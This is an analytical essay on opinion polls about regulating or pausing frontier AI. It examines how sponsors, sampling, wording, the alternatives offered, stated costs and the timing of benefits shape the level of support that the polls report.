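Young adults were more worried than older adults in several polls from 2026. AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than those aged 60 or over. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 59% of people in their thirties and 53% of people aged 40 or over. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Generation Z, the youngest adults, were the most pessimistic about jobs.

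Bryson Gillette found the opposite for superhuman AI. Of the people who opposed developing it under current conditions, 45% were 55 or older, while 39% of its supporters were between 18 and 34. We can use these shares to estimate opposition within each age group. About 38% of American adults are 55 or older. If the sample matched that, roughly 76% of the older group were opposed (0.64 × 0.45 / 0.38), against 57% of everyone younger. CBS News (2026) results on jobs also differed from Quinnipiac's. In the May CBS survey, most people of all ages expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but younger people were somewhat less likely to.

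The two sets of results may partly reflect attitudes to different things. A 22-year-old asked about AI today may think of a hiring freeze or of classmates who no longer write their own essays, and still be curious about a machine that could cure diseases. Attitudes also changed between the surveys. Bryson Gillette did its interviews in autumn 2025, and Gallup found that in 2026 attitudes cooled most among young adults.

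Concern also does not rise or fall steadily with age. In Annenberg's survey of February and March, 73% of people aged 65 or over and 70% of those under 30 said the government did too little to regulate AI, but only 57% of people aged 30 to 49 agreed. In the summer survey, the figure was 74% for the youngest group and 70% for the oldest. Whether young people look more worried therefore depends partly on which age group they are compared with. The summer survey included only 213 people under 30, which makes their figure uncertain by at least six points either way, so the change in which group ranked highest may be due to chance. CBS News concluded in September that views did not closely follow age.

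### Sponsors, samples and wording

Several of these polls come from organisations with a stake in the answer.

| Pollster | Paid for or published by | Dates | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | News agency and research centre | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults, probability panel |
| YouGov | CBS News | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults, opt-in panel |
| Ipsos | ABC News and the Washington Post | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults, probability panel |
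| Data for Progress | Data for Progress | Released 9 September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters |
| Bryson Gillette | Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults, text messages and online panel |
| YouGov | AI Policy Institute | 2023 | 1,001 adults |

A sponsor can get a helpful result without tampering with anyone's answers, because it chooses the topics and wording, can withhold an unfavorable poll, and writes the press release. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, described its survey as "a clear mandate" for caution and independent oversight. The answers do support caution, but a prohibition that lasts until there is proof of safety is considerably more popular in the institute's data than a permanent one.

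AP-NORC and Ipsos use *probability panels*, whose members the pollster picked at random and invited to join. Opt-in panels let people volunteer, and it is hard to predict which way this will move the result. Volunteers who are at ease with technology would make the public look less worried than it is, but some people click through a survey for the reward without reading it, and if they tend to choose "support" or "agree", they will inflate the figure for whatever the pollster proposes. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey of opt-in panels that used attention checks to catch people who were not reading the questions and gave less weight to anyone who failed them.

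The published margins of error don't settle the matter, because they cover only the chance variation in a random sample. Pollsters also don't all calculate them the same way. Bryson Gillette's ±2.2 points is what the standard formula gives for a simple random sample of 2,000 people. AP-NORC has a slightly larger sample but reports a wider margin, ±2.9 points, presumably because it allows for the extra uncertainty that weighting adds.

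Wording can matter more than any of this. In October 2026, Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, an advocacy group that wants strong AI rules, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports that between 60% and 65% in each state agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to the survival of humanity. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk of extinction. The two results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% over the next century can agree that AI "could eventually" threaten humanity but probably wouldn't call the risk high.

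Asking people whether they agree with a statement also raises the figure, because some respondents will agree with almost anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in ten does this. Ten points of the agreement with "AI could threaten humanity" would then come from habit, and so would ten points of the agreement with "fears about AI are exaggerated". A pollster can measure the effect by giving each statement to a different half of the sample. If 60% agree with the first and 50% with the second, the total is more than 100%, so at least some of them are agreeing out of habit.

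The same tendency seems to be at work in Bryson Gillette's survey, where people rated several approaches to AI one at a time. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, so at least a third supported both. A person could consistently want a pause first and slow development afterwards. But among people who work on AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavy regulation, so some of them must have supported both.

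Before the policy questions, Bryson Gillette's respondents also read descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI, including a statement that many researchers think AI could go from one to the other in months or even weeks. They then rated lists of benefits and risks, and found good reasons on both sides. Two-thirds thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and nearly as many thought possible extinction was a good reason not to. But when they answered the policy questions, they had just spent several minutes thinking about superintelligence, which most voters haven't done. The phrase "until safety is proven" also favours the pause, because opposing it seems to mean supporting unsafe AI.

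The survey also appears to show that better-informed people are more cautious. Among adults who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. Part of this gap may come from the quiz, which counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who fear AI are more likely to believe both, whether or not they know much about it.

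Pollsters have to leave out most of a bill when they summarise it, and they often leave out the parts people would dislike. Common Dreams describes the Sanders and Casar proposal as a ban on programs that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. Sanders and Casar's first summary went much further, covering systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks. In their announcement, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, they said the aim was to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans can't control. Few voters will defend oligarchs, and a question worded like the announcement would measure approval of the bill's purpose. A question that mentioned a pause with no fixed end, or prison terms of up to 20 years, might well have got less than 68% support.

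The best-supported findings come from separate polls by organizations with no stake in the bill. Ipsos and Annenberg asked slightly different questions, and both found that about two-thirds of Americans want more AI regulation, including 80% of Democrats and more than half of Republicans. AP-NORC found that eight times as many people think AI is moving too fast as too slow. Support for a pause is less certain. Surveys from Data for Progress and the Future of Life Institute found about two-thirds in favor, but Politico found 48%, with about a fifth of people choosing neither side. Most voters also preferred milder rules to a ban when the AI Policy Institute made them choose in June 2026, with 66% choosing mandatory standards and 21% a ban on more powerful systems.

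## Does support survive when the question names a cost or another option?

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, respondents preferred mandatory standards to a ban by three to one. But when asked to choose between the same ban and no regulation at all, they preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. The survey could therefore be cited to claim either that most voters want a ban or that few do.

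### One ban, two alternatives

The ban was temporary, so it was closer to a pause. According to the question wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), it would be illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe. Under the no-regulation option, the people who use AI would bear all responsibility for illegal acts. The standards option required companies to build in safeguards against extreme risks, such as AI helping someone to make a bioweapon or escaping human control.

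The survey also covered data centres in the respondent's own community. The table gives the share of voters who chose the ban in each case.

| Choice | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on more powerful AI, rather than no regulation | 63% | 73% | 56% | 60% |
| Ban on more powerful AI, rather than mandatory standards | 21% | 26% | 18% | 19% |
| No new local data centres, rather than data centres without AI rules | 57% | 63% | 49% | 59% |
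| No new local data centres, rather than data centres with AI safeguards | 38% | 44% | 29% | 41% |

At least 42% of voters chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over standards. Voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to the ban by 66% to 21%. Even with the smallest possible overlap between those two groups of standards supporters, 44% of voters (78 + 66 − 100) preferred standards to both alternatives, and at most 21% would rank the ban first.

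A single figure for "support for a ban" means little unless we know what people were comparing the ban with, and a yes-or-no question leaves them to imagine the alternative. Data for Progress found 68% support for the Sanders and Casar proposal, and Bryson Gillette found just under two-thirds for an immediate pause. Both results are close to the 63%, which suggests that many respondents were comparing the proposal with doing nothing. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a memo from an advocacy group, claims that voters "support aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI", which combines two policies that most voters in the June survey saw very differently.

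The 63% figure is the better guide to public support for a ban if bills on standards have failed and Congress is considering only the ban. If standards are still an option, the 21% figure is more relevant, and an opponent can defeat the ban by proposing standards, without having to defend unregulated AI. The survey did not ask people to choose between the ban and voluntary testing, which is closest to current federal policy.

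The 21% may still understate how many people would want a ban in a real debate. The standards option described safeguards that stop AI from evading human control, as if companies knew how to build them. Many supporters of a ban doubt that they do. Respondents who accepted the description had little reason to want a ban, because standards seemed to offer the same safety without one. A fairer test would tell half the sample that experts disagree about whether such safeguards would work.

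The same survey also shows how much wording matters. About 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. That is nearly a pause on superintelligence, yet at least 61% of voters agreed with it but did not choose the ban over standards. Some of them probably agree with most survey statements. Others may have seen no contradiction, since the ban covered every system more powerful than today's, including many that would still be less capable than people. A strict standard could also forbid smarter-than-human AI until someone shows that it can be controlled.

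The institute's report calls partisan differences "negligible" and says the widest gap in the study is 11 points, on export controls. But its own toplines show a 17-point gap when the choice is between a ban and no regulation, with Republicans more willing than Democrats to leave AI unregulated. When the choice is between a ban and standards, about two-thirds of each party choose standards. The gap is then eight points, which could be due to chance because the survey included only about 340 Republicans.

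Opposition to data centres fell by 19 points when the alternative included safeguards, less than half the fall in support for the ban on more powerful AI. One likely reason is that the safeguards were rules for AI systems and retraining for workers, which would not address neighbours' worries about electricity bills. According to Common Dreams, an Associated Press poll in September found that about 60% of voters supported limits on new data centres, with concerns about local water supplies and electricity prices.

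The AI Policy Institute's press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* overstates how persuasive the safeguards were. It claims "majority support once safety guardrails are attached", but only 47% chose a regulated data centre over none. It also says that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a regulated data centre, but the question behind those figures offered only a regulated or an unregulated one. Democrats split 44% to 44% when the choice was between a regulated data centre and none.

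### Losing ground to China

Neither question about the ban on more powerful AI mentioned a cost. The institute's report says its central questions came "with the counterargument attached", but the published wording of these two contains no counterargument. The 42-point fall therefore shows how offering another option affects support for a ban, but not how naming a cost would affect it.

Several pollsters have tested the most familiar cost, the risk that China takes the lead. In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to weigh stricter AI rules against the risk of losing America's lead to China. A majority still wanted the rules, Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Support was weaker among Republicans than Democrats, but more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it.

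A year earlier, the firm had asked 2,299 voters about rules that would make American companies less competitive globally, and majorities in every party supported them. Swartz doesn't say how large the majorities were. Republicans may have since become less willing because "China" is more alarming than "less competitive", or because their opinion of regulation changed.

In the 2025 survey, most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development. They were willing to risk something they valued, which makes the result more convincing than if they had been indifferent to China. But "stricter rules" might shorten that lead by only a few months, while a long pause could end it, so someone could support stricter rules but oppose a long pause.

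*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports the biggest majority, from a December 2025 Fox News poll. Eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to manage the risks, and two in ten rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox's pollsters chose the 1,001 registered voters at random from a national voter file, so the sample is probably better than an opt-in panel. The question is less useful, because voters could favour care without accepting that China would pull ahead, or without wanting a law. When Fox asked who should oversee AI, 28% said the tech industry, 26% said state governments and 24% said Congress.

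Public First, a London research firm, conducted a poll for Politico in September 2026 in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Spain. Respondents had to choose between letting their country fall behind in AI for the sake of safety and keeping up even if that meant taking risks. About 53% of people in Britain and Canada chose to fall behind, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian account of the poll. Nearly half of Americans who voted for Trump in 2024 said the United States should not fall behind.

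France was almost evenly divided. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* reports that 42.6% would accept falling behind and 40.2% would not, a difference well within the margin of error. Half of French men would not accept falling behind, compared with 31% of women. Yet when the same sample chose between pausing AI and continuing to develop it, the pause led by 15 points. Some people who favour a pause seem to hesitate when asked to consider their country's position in the world. In Britain, by contrast, slightly more people accepted falling behind than supported a pause.

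Americans' answers about rivalry with China also depend on what pollsters compare it with. The Los Angeles Times reports that in the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was highly important to keep AI under human control, but slightly under half said the same of competing with China. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, by contrast, 71% gave priority to keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, and 17% to developers' freedom to innovate. A week later, the institute asked about selling advanced AI chips abroad, and *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* reports that 64% wanted to restrict sales when national security required it, while 25% wanted to maximise exports.

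Voters therefore seem willing to give up company profits to keep an advantage over China, and to give up at least some of that advantage to gain control over AI. Opponents of a pause would probably persuade more people by warning about China than about the companies' losses. An international agreement could remove much of the conflict between limiting AI and competing with China, but voters are divided on working with other countries. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 51% said the United States should coordinate its AI regulation with other countries, and 49% preferred to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while six in ten Republicans preferred acting independently.

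### Slower development

Swartz writes that American voters generally support rules for safety and data security even if those rules slow AI development. Pollsters often treat slower development as a drawback of regulation, but 64% of Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, and for them slowing it is a benefit. Support for these rules is therefore weak evidence of what people would sacrifice.

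The AI Policy Institute gave voters one sentence from supporters and one from critics before asking about a policy. In one question, it told them that opponents of a bill requiring safety tests before release thought the bill would slow innovation and give the government too much control. Even so, 71% supported the bill and 13% opposed it. Support was 70% for cybersecurity requirements, which critics said would be costly for companies and slow them down.

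Respondents can dismiss a cost that the question attributes to opponents. If they read that opponents say a law will slow innovation, they may decide that the opponents are exaggerating, especially if those opponents are likely to be AI companies. The wording "even if this means slower progress" presents the loss as a fact, although many respondents will still doubt it. Neither version specifies how much progress would slow or which products would be delayed.

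Support was lower in a question that included China among several objections. It proposed shared international safety standards and gave opponents' view that these would constrain American AI, increase foreign governments' influence over US companies and slow progress while China carried on. About 55% were in favour and 26% against. Among Republicans, 49% were in favour and 33% against. Either the mention of China or the prospect of foreign influence may have put some people off, and the question doesn't separate the two.

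YouGov's *Where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence* also found that most people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain considered effective regulation more important than encouraging development, with shares ranging from 55% to 73% by country. Respondents were ranking two goals, so someone could favor regulation and still oppose any rule that delayed a product they wanted.

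### Giving up the benefits

Politico's poll is unusual because it asked about a pause and mentioned what people would miss. One option said that AI was already good enough, so further development should pause to reduce the risks. The other was to continue for the sake of "significant benefits". Irtafax, a Ukrainian-language account of the poll, reports that 45.1% to 50.8% of people across the six countries chose a pause and 30.6% to 39.8% chose to continue. Support for a pause was lowest in Germany and highest in Britain. In most of the countries, a pause was the most popular answer but did not reach half, as To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026) notes.

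In the United States, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted to continue, and voters were more divided by party than in Europe. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 favoured a pause by 58% to 28%, and Trump voters by 44% to 40%. About 22% of all respondents didn't know, compared with 13% of Harris voters and 16% of Trump voters, so people who backed neither candidate must have been unsure more often. Many of them probably didn't vote.

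The table compares this result with answers to the AI Policy Institute's questions about milder policies. Each question included the supporters' argument as well as the objections shown.

| Policy | Cost or objection in the question | In favour | Against | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% | AI Policy Institute |
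| Cybersecurity requirements | Costly compliance, slower development | 70% | 14% | AI Policy Institute |
| Formal safety review | Red tape, slower innovation, government control | 65% | 19% | AI Policy Institute |
| Government testing for security risks | Slower American AI development, government influence | 59% | 23% | AI Policy Institute |
| Shared international standards | Foreign influence, slower progress while China carries on | 55% | 26% | AI Policy Institute |
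| Pause on more advanced AI | Giving up "significant benefits" | 48% | 31% | Politico (US figures) |

The pause has the least support, but it's also the strictest policy, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the cost. To find out, a pollster would have to describe the same pause to two random halves of a sample and mention the benefits to only one of them.

The wording may have led people to underestimate what a pause would give up. "AI is good enough" is an argument for stopping, and it can make people think of chatbots. "Significant benefits" could mean anything from a better phone assistant to a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Bryson Gillette found that two-thirds of Americans thought solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, so support for a pause might well be lower if the question named a treatment.

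Timing could also have raised support for the pause. Public First interviewed people on 13–15 September, just after the head of Anthropic had called for slower development and while warnings from the company's staff were in the news. Trump's claim on 14 September that the risk of extinction was a hoax could have had the opposite effect.

Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, thinks support for a pause will fade. According to Digi24, he pointed out that at least a third of people in every country except Spain rarely or never used AI. He argued that they had heard frightening stories about it but had not felt its benefits, and that experience with AI would eventually offset their fear.

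Comparing age groups is a rough way to check this, because young people use AI more, but the evidence conflicts. In the Fox poll, voters under 30 were three times as likely as those aged 65 or over to use AI monthly, and also more likely to want a careful approach. But in the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 or over. Young and older people also differ in many other ways, such as job security. A better test would follow the same people as they began to use AI more.

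### Jobs, taxes and household bills

The economic effects of AI can raise or lower support for limits. A conjoint experiment in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China tested how economic concerns and concerns about principles such as privacy and transparency affect demand for restrictions on AI. Participants might, for example, choose between a workplace system that monitors staff without their consent but leads the company to hire more people, and one that asks for consent but replaces some of the staff. Both kinds of concern strongly affected demand for restrictions, and countries differed considerably in how much weight people gave to principles relative to economics when deciding what to prohibit.

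That experiment concerns the economic harm or benefit of an AI system. With a pause on frontier AI, the question is what people would put up with to prevent a catastrophe. Someone who wants to ban a system because it replaces workers may also oppose a pause that closes a chip factory in her town. Someone who expects AI to take his job could support a pause despite almost any hardship it caused, without caring much about extinction.

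Economic losses might reduce support for a pause more than losing a lead over China would. In the AP-NORC poll, most adults rated growing the economy as highly important for AI policy, while slightly under half gave competing with China that rating. But people may not connect the economy with their own income unless a question mentions the link.

The polls described so far mention only vague costs, such as slower innovation or lost benefits. A more specific question would state how large the cost is and who would bear it, for example a tax of $300 a year or a one-in-fifty chance of losing your job. Vague costs are easy to accept because respondents can imagine they are small or assume that someone else will bear them.

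No published study appears to have put a household price on an AI pause. The amounts could be large. In the earlier example, a limit that lowered GDP by 1% cost about $2.9 trillion over ten years. That is around $850 a year for each American, or a little over $2,000 for a household of average size. A study could show each person one version of a pause, chosen at random, and vary four things:

- the cost to the household, for instance nothing, $100, $500 or $2,000 a year;
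- how people pay, such as a tax, dearer online services, a smaller pay rise or a greater risk of unemployment;
- how much the pause reduces the risk of catastrophe;
- the alternative, which could be no regulation or mandatory standards.

As an invented example, suppose 62% of people supported a pause if it was free, 55% if it cost households $100 a year, 41% at $500 and 24% at $2,000. If support fell steadily between those amounts, it would drop to 50% at about $240. A poll that didn't mention the cost would then show majority support for a $2,000 pause, even though only 24% would support it if they knew the price.

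Varying the reduction in risk would show how seriously people took the dollar amounts. If they would pay $240 to remove a tenth of the danger and the same $240 to remove all of it, they would be expressing approval of safety in general, and the figure would be a poor guide to what costs they would accept from a real government.

The alternative affects how much people would pay for a limit as much as it affects whether they support one. A voter might pay $500 a year for a pause if the only other choice were no regulation, but nothing extra if the other choice were mandatory standards that she thought would keep her just as safe.

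## How does the timing of costs and benefits change support?

How long voters must wait for the benefit of a pause on frontier AI may affect whether they accept its cost. Economists describe such choices with a short rule. A person accepts a cost *C* now if

p × B / (1 + r)^t > C

- *B* is the benefit;
- *t* is the delay in years;
- *r* is the discount rate, roughly the percentage by which the person marks the benefit down for each year of waiting;
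- *p* is the probability, in the person's own view, that the benefit will arrive.

Suppose a limit costs 100 now and would bring a benefit worth 300 later. Someone who is certain of the benefit and discounts at 3% a year values it at 259 if it comes after 5 years, and accepts the limit. If it comes after 40 years, the same person values it at 92 and refuses. Someone who doesn't discount future benefits at all, but sees only a 30% chance that this one will come, values it at 90 and also refuses.

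These two people would look alike in a poll, but different things would persuade them. The impatient man would change his mind if the benefit came within 37 years, or if it grew to about 330. A guarantee wouldn't persuade him, because he already believes the promise. The doubtful woman would accept if she thought the promise had a better than one in three chance of being kept, so a regulator she trusted might persuade her. An earlier date would persuade her only if it made the promise more believable.

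People often doubt more that a benefit will arrive the longer it is delayed. For example, a third voter might be perfectly patient but think there is a 3% chance each year that some government will drop the limit and waste the sacrifice.

| Voter | Value of 300 after 5 years | Value of 300 after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient: discounts at 3% a year, no doubts | 259 | 92 |
| Doubtful: no discounting, sees a 30% chance of success | 90 | 90 |
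| Fears repeal: no discounting, 3% chance of repeal each year | 258 | 89 |

Voters who fear that a policy will be repealed before its benefits arrive would give nearly the same answers as impatient voters, whenever the benefits are due. Researchers who vary only that date can't tell impatience from doubt, so they also have to vary or measure people's confidence that the benefits will arrive. The experiments that have tried to do this concern pensions, climate change and other policies, but not AI.

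### Pension reform in 5 years or 40

The best-known study of this question is an experiment on Social Security, the American public pension scheme. In an early version, *Does Timing Matter?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2008) surveyed 1,067 adults from a panel that the polling firm had recruited by dialling random telephone numbers. Everyone read that the scheme would run short of money, forcing large tax rises and benefit cuts, and that a reform could prevent this through smaller tax rises and cuts that began immediately. Participants were randomly told that the shortfall, and so the benefit from reform, was 5, 10 or 40 years away.

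Most people opposed the reform, but support was 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 when the benefit was 5 years away than when it was 40 years away. That gap was about as large as the one between people with and without a college degree. About half of the drop came between 5 and 10 years. Jacobs and Matthews (2013) put the gap between 5 and 40 years at "nearly 20 percent" in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, but didn't explain how they calculated it.

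The experiment may understate the effect of a 40-year wait, because many participants did not believe the wait would be that long. Asked afterwards when Social Security would get into trouble, the 40-year group gave a median answer of 20 years and the 5-year group gave 6.

To separate doubt from impatience, the researchers compared people by how much tax revenue they thought the government wasted. Among those who thought it wasted a lot, willingness to pay for the reform was 18.4 points lower when the benefit was 40 years away instead of 5. Among those who thought it wasted less, the delay made no detectable difference. Simple impatience should have affected both groups. The published article, *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012), reports little evidence of impatience and concludes that much of the bias towards the present comes from uncertainty about whether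 a policy will work and whether later politicians will stick to it.

The 18.4-point gap is less reliable than it looks. It comes from one of three questions about support, and only from respondents who had not read a reassurance that experts expected the plan to work. Overall trust in government, measured on a three-part scale, made no difference to the effect of timing, and neither did two of the three parts on their own. Researchers who divide a sample in several ways will sometimes find a large gap by chance. Trust was also not randomly assigned, and people who trust the government with money may be more hopeful about the future in general.

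A more direct test would make the promise more believable. In the 2008 analysis, the reassurance barely changed how likely people thought the reform was to succeed, and it did not clearly reduce the effect of timing. By 2013, Jacobs and Matthews reported that the reassurance significantly reduced the effect. They also mention follow-up studies in which people were more willing to pay into a fund reserved by law for one purpose.

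Another result suggests that few people do anything like the calculation at the start of this section. For some respondents, the benefit stayed the same size however long the delay, so the yearly return on their sacrifice fell from about 15% at 5 years to about 2% at 40. For others, the benefit grew with the delay to keep the return steady, but they were no more willing to wait. People responded to the length of the delay but apparently not to the return, so the rule is more useful for sorting their reasons than for predicting their answers.

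### More patient than expected

A conjoint experiment in Finland in February 2019 found that voters were less impatient than politicians tend to assume. Each of the 830 participants compared seven pairs of policies on subjects such as health, education and immigration. Benefits that arrived after 5 to 10 years were as popular as benefits within 2 years, so people would wait past the next election. A delay of 20 to 30 years made people 3.7 percentage points less likely to choose a policy, compared with about 19 points for a significant tax increase.

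The effect of delay did not differ detectably between Finns who trusted politicians and those who didn't. The researchers took this as a challenge to Jacobs and Matthews, but the two experiments may be closer than that. The Finnish policies came with a statement of how likely the benefits were, as a feature separate from the date. In the pension experiment, most people had to judge the likelihood for themselves. Someone who already knows that a benefit is "very likely" has less reason to take a distant date as a bad sign, and less need to trust the politicians in charge. What remains is mostly impatience, and in Finland there was little of it. (The Finnish test of trust was also weak, since only 87 people fell into the most trusting group.)

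The format probably mattered too. The Americans read at length about one reform and the sacrifice it required of workers and pensioners. The Finns scanned pairs of policies with seven features each, so they had to divide their attention between the date and the other features.

A small tax increase hardly affected Finnish respondents' choices when a policy's benefits came early, but it reduced support by about seven points when the benefits were 20 to 30 years away. The researchers tested many combinations, and this result was only just statistically significant, so it may be a fluke. If it is real, it is a concern for supporters of a limit on AI, because even a small cost can reduce support when the benefits are distant.

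British voters' support for life-saving government programmes fell further when the benefits were delayed much longer. In *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, Barnfield (2024) asked 2,405 people to choose between programmes that would save from 500 to 100,000 lives. People were 8 points less likely to choose a programme if its benefits would come shortly after their death rather than within their lifetime, and 14 points less likely if the benefits would come long after their death. Among those aged 55 and over, support was 19 points lower for a programme with a 50-year delay than for one with a 10-year delay, and 32 points lower for one with a 100-year delay.

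Support kept declining as the benefits moved further into the future, with little sign of the sharp fall Barnfield had expected at the point where respondents could no longer benefit themselves. People also preferred a programme that saved many lives later to one that saved fewer lives soon. Of all these experiments, this one is the closest to the choice about limiting AI, because the benefit is lives saved, including those of people not yet born.

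But the British respondents gave up very little. The most expensive programme cost £500 million, or about £7 per person in the country, and respondents had to choose one of the two programmes on offer, so nobody could refuse to pay. Their answers show that people count future lives when they compare programmes, but not whether they would accept a noticeable drop in income to save those lives. The descriptions also did not state how likely each programme was to succeed, so some of the decline over 50 or 100 years may again reflect doubt that the programmes would work.

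### Patience and concern for the future

If impatience were the main obstacle to supporting long-term policies, patient people should support them more than impatient people do. Testing this requires a measure of patience that isn't affected by dislike of risk, because someone who takes $15 today over $20 next month may do so because they doubt the $20 will ever come.

Bechtel, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring time preferences in large surveys*, adapted a laboratory method for this. Participants made 24 choices about how to divide money between a sooner and a later date, and could take it all at once or split it. The researchers then fitted each person's answers to a formula for how much he or she valued a combination of payments, where the sooner one came today and the later one *k* days afterwards:

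value = sooner^α + β × δ^k × later^α

Here δ measures patience, β measures any special preference for money today, and α measures attitude to risk. People who are indifferent to risk have an α of 1 and put all the money on whichever date pays more. Risk-averse people have a lower α and tend to split the money between dates. Researchers can estimate δ by changing the delay, and α by changing the reward for waiting while keeping the delay the same.

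In one survey, participants chose whether to pay for repairs to local water pipes through level payments over five years or through payments that started low and rose. Participants with above-average patience were 5 to 7 points more likely to choose level payments, as the theory predicts. But in another survey, patience did not predict support for cutting emissions, removing carbon from the air, reducing public debt or investing in people's skills.

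This weakens the idea that voters resist such policies because they are impatient, though it doesn't directly show that they resist because of doubt. The method measures patience over delays of weeks, such as five weeks, and someone willing to wait a month for $20 may still never think about 2070. The scores also hardly varied from person to person.

Respondents to the same survey also rated their own patience, and those ratings did predict support for long-term policies. But they also predicted support for 90 days of paid maternity leave, which involves no long wait. Bechtel and colleagues suspect that people who like to present themselves well both claim to be patient and endorse worthy policies. Questionnaires about how much people care about future generations could have the same problem.

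*Valuing the Future* (2024) tracks how people's outlook changes, using a survey that interviewed 9,500 Americans in 2010, 2012 and 2014. Becoming a parent raised support for immediate action on climate change by 4.3 percentage points compared with similar people who had no child. Only 187 respondents became parents, and having a baby changes much more than a person's sense of time. But in two experiments, people prompted to think about children also showed longer time horizons and more support.

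These results differ from Bechtel's partly because "time horizon" covers separate things. In terms of the rule, new parents may count a larger benefit *B*, because the future now includes someone they love, without discounting the future at a lower rate. A test with money over a few weeks would miss that change. The change would increase support for a limit on AI most if the danger fell within the child's lifetime. A baby born today could live into the next century but is already alive, so a parent's concern for that child doesn't necessarily extend to people born in 2150.

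### When the costs arrive

Politicians often try to soften a painful policy by phasing it in. Jacobs and Matthews note, for example, that Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan scheduled their deepest cuts to public pensions to begin more than a decade after the laws passed. Impatient voters should like this, because later costs matter less to them.

Michael Bechtel, Kenneth Scheve and Elisabeth van Lieshout surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, Germany and France about how households should pay for an international climate agreement. Respondents could choose costs that stayed constant, rose, fell, or rose and then fell, with the same average cost in each case. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Funding climate action policies* (2020), 58% chose constant costs and only 12% chose rising ones. Most people still preferred constant costs when the total reached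 2% of GDP. In a conjoint experiment in the same study, constant costs also drew less opposition than rising ones.

People who chose constant costs said these would make it easier to budget and plan. Those who preferred costs that started low wanted time to adjust, or hoped that wage rises would make the later payments easier.

The result is poor evidence that voters are patient, because a rising schedule saves an impatient person little. Five yearly payments of 100 add up to 500, as do payments of 50, 75, 100, 125 and 150. To someone who discounts at 3% a year, the level payments are equivalent to paying 472 today and the rising ones to paying 465. The slight convenience of level payments could easily be worth more than the difference of 7.

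Nobody has run this experiment for a limit on AI, whose costs would be hard to keep level. If a pause reduced annual economic growth by 0.1 percentage points, the average American's share of output would be about $85 lower in the first year and $850 lower in the tenth. People in the climate study liked this kind of rising schedule least. Unlike a carbon tax, though, slower growth doesn't appear on a bill, and many people would never know what they had lost. A fee to pay for inspectors could stay constant, but it would be a small part of the total cost.

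### Growing dependence on AI

The costs of a limit also depend on when it starts. In his paper on capping computing power, Barnett argues that it will become harder to win support for restraint as society comes to rely on AI. Firms and armed forces will build their work around it, investors will fund data centres on the assumption that models keep improving, and some people will have AI companions they do not want to lose. The costs of a limit that voters notice will then grow, even if the danger from AI still outweighs them. He classes this dependence as difficult to reverse.

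Suppose, using invented numbers, that a limit would cost 100 if it began today, and that this cost grows 15% with each year of delay as people come to depend more on AI. A voter who sees a 60% chance of gaining 300 from the limit, and does not discount the future, values it at 180. She would accept it after a four-year delay (at a cost of 175) but not after five (201). If a serious accident then convinced her that the chance was 90%, she would value the limit at 270 and accept it again, but only through the seventh year. Whether delay helps or hurts support therefore depends on whether evidence of danger grows faster than dependence on AI.

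Barnett doesn't estimate how fast dependence grows, and he acknowledges that job losses and criminal uses of AI could instead turn the public towards supporting limits. People who depend on today's systems also may not lose much from a pause on training. A hospital that relies on an existing model could keep using it. It would miss an upgrade, but people mind that less than losing something they already have.

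The argument is stronger if governments wait until a dangerous model exists. Blocking the training of the next model would no longer be enough, and the law would have to restrict how people used the existing one. Dependence would then matter a great deal, because the limit might take away a system that businesses and patients already used every day.

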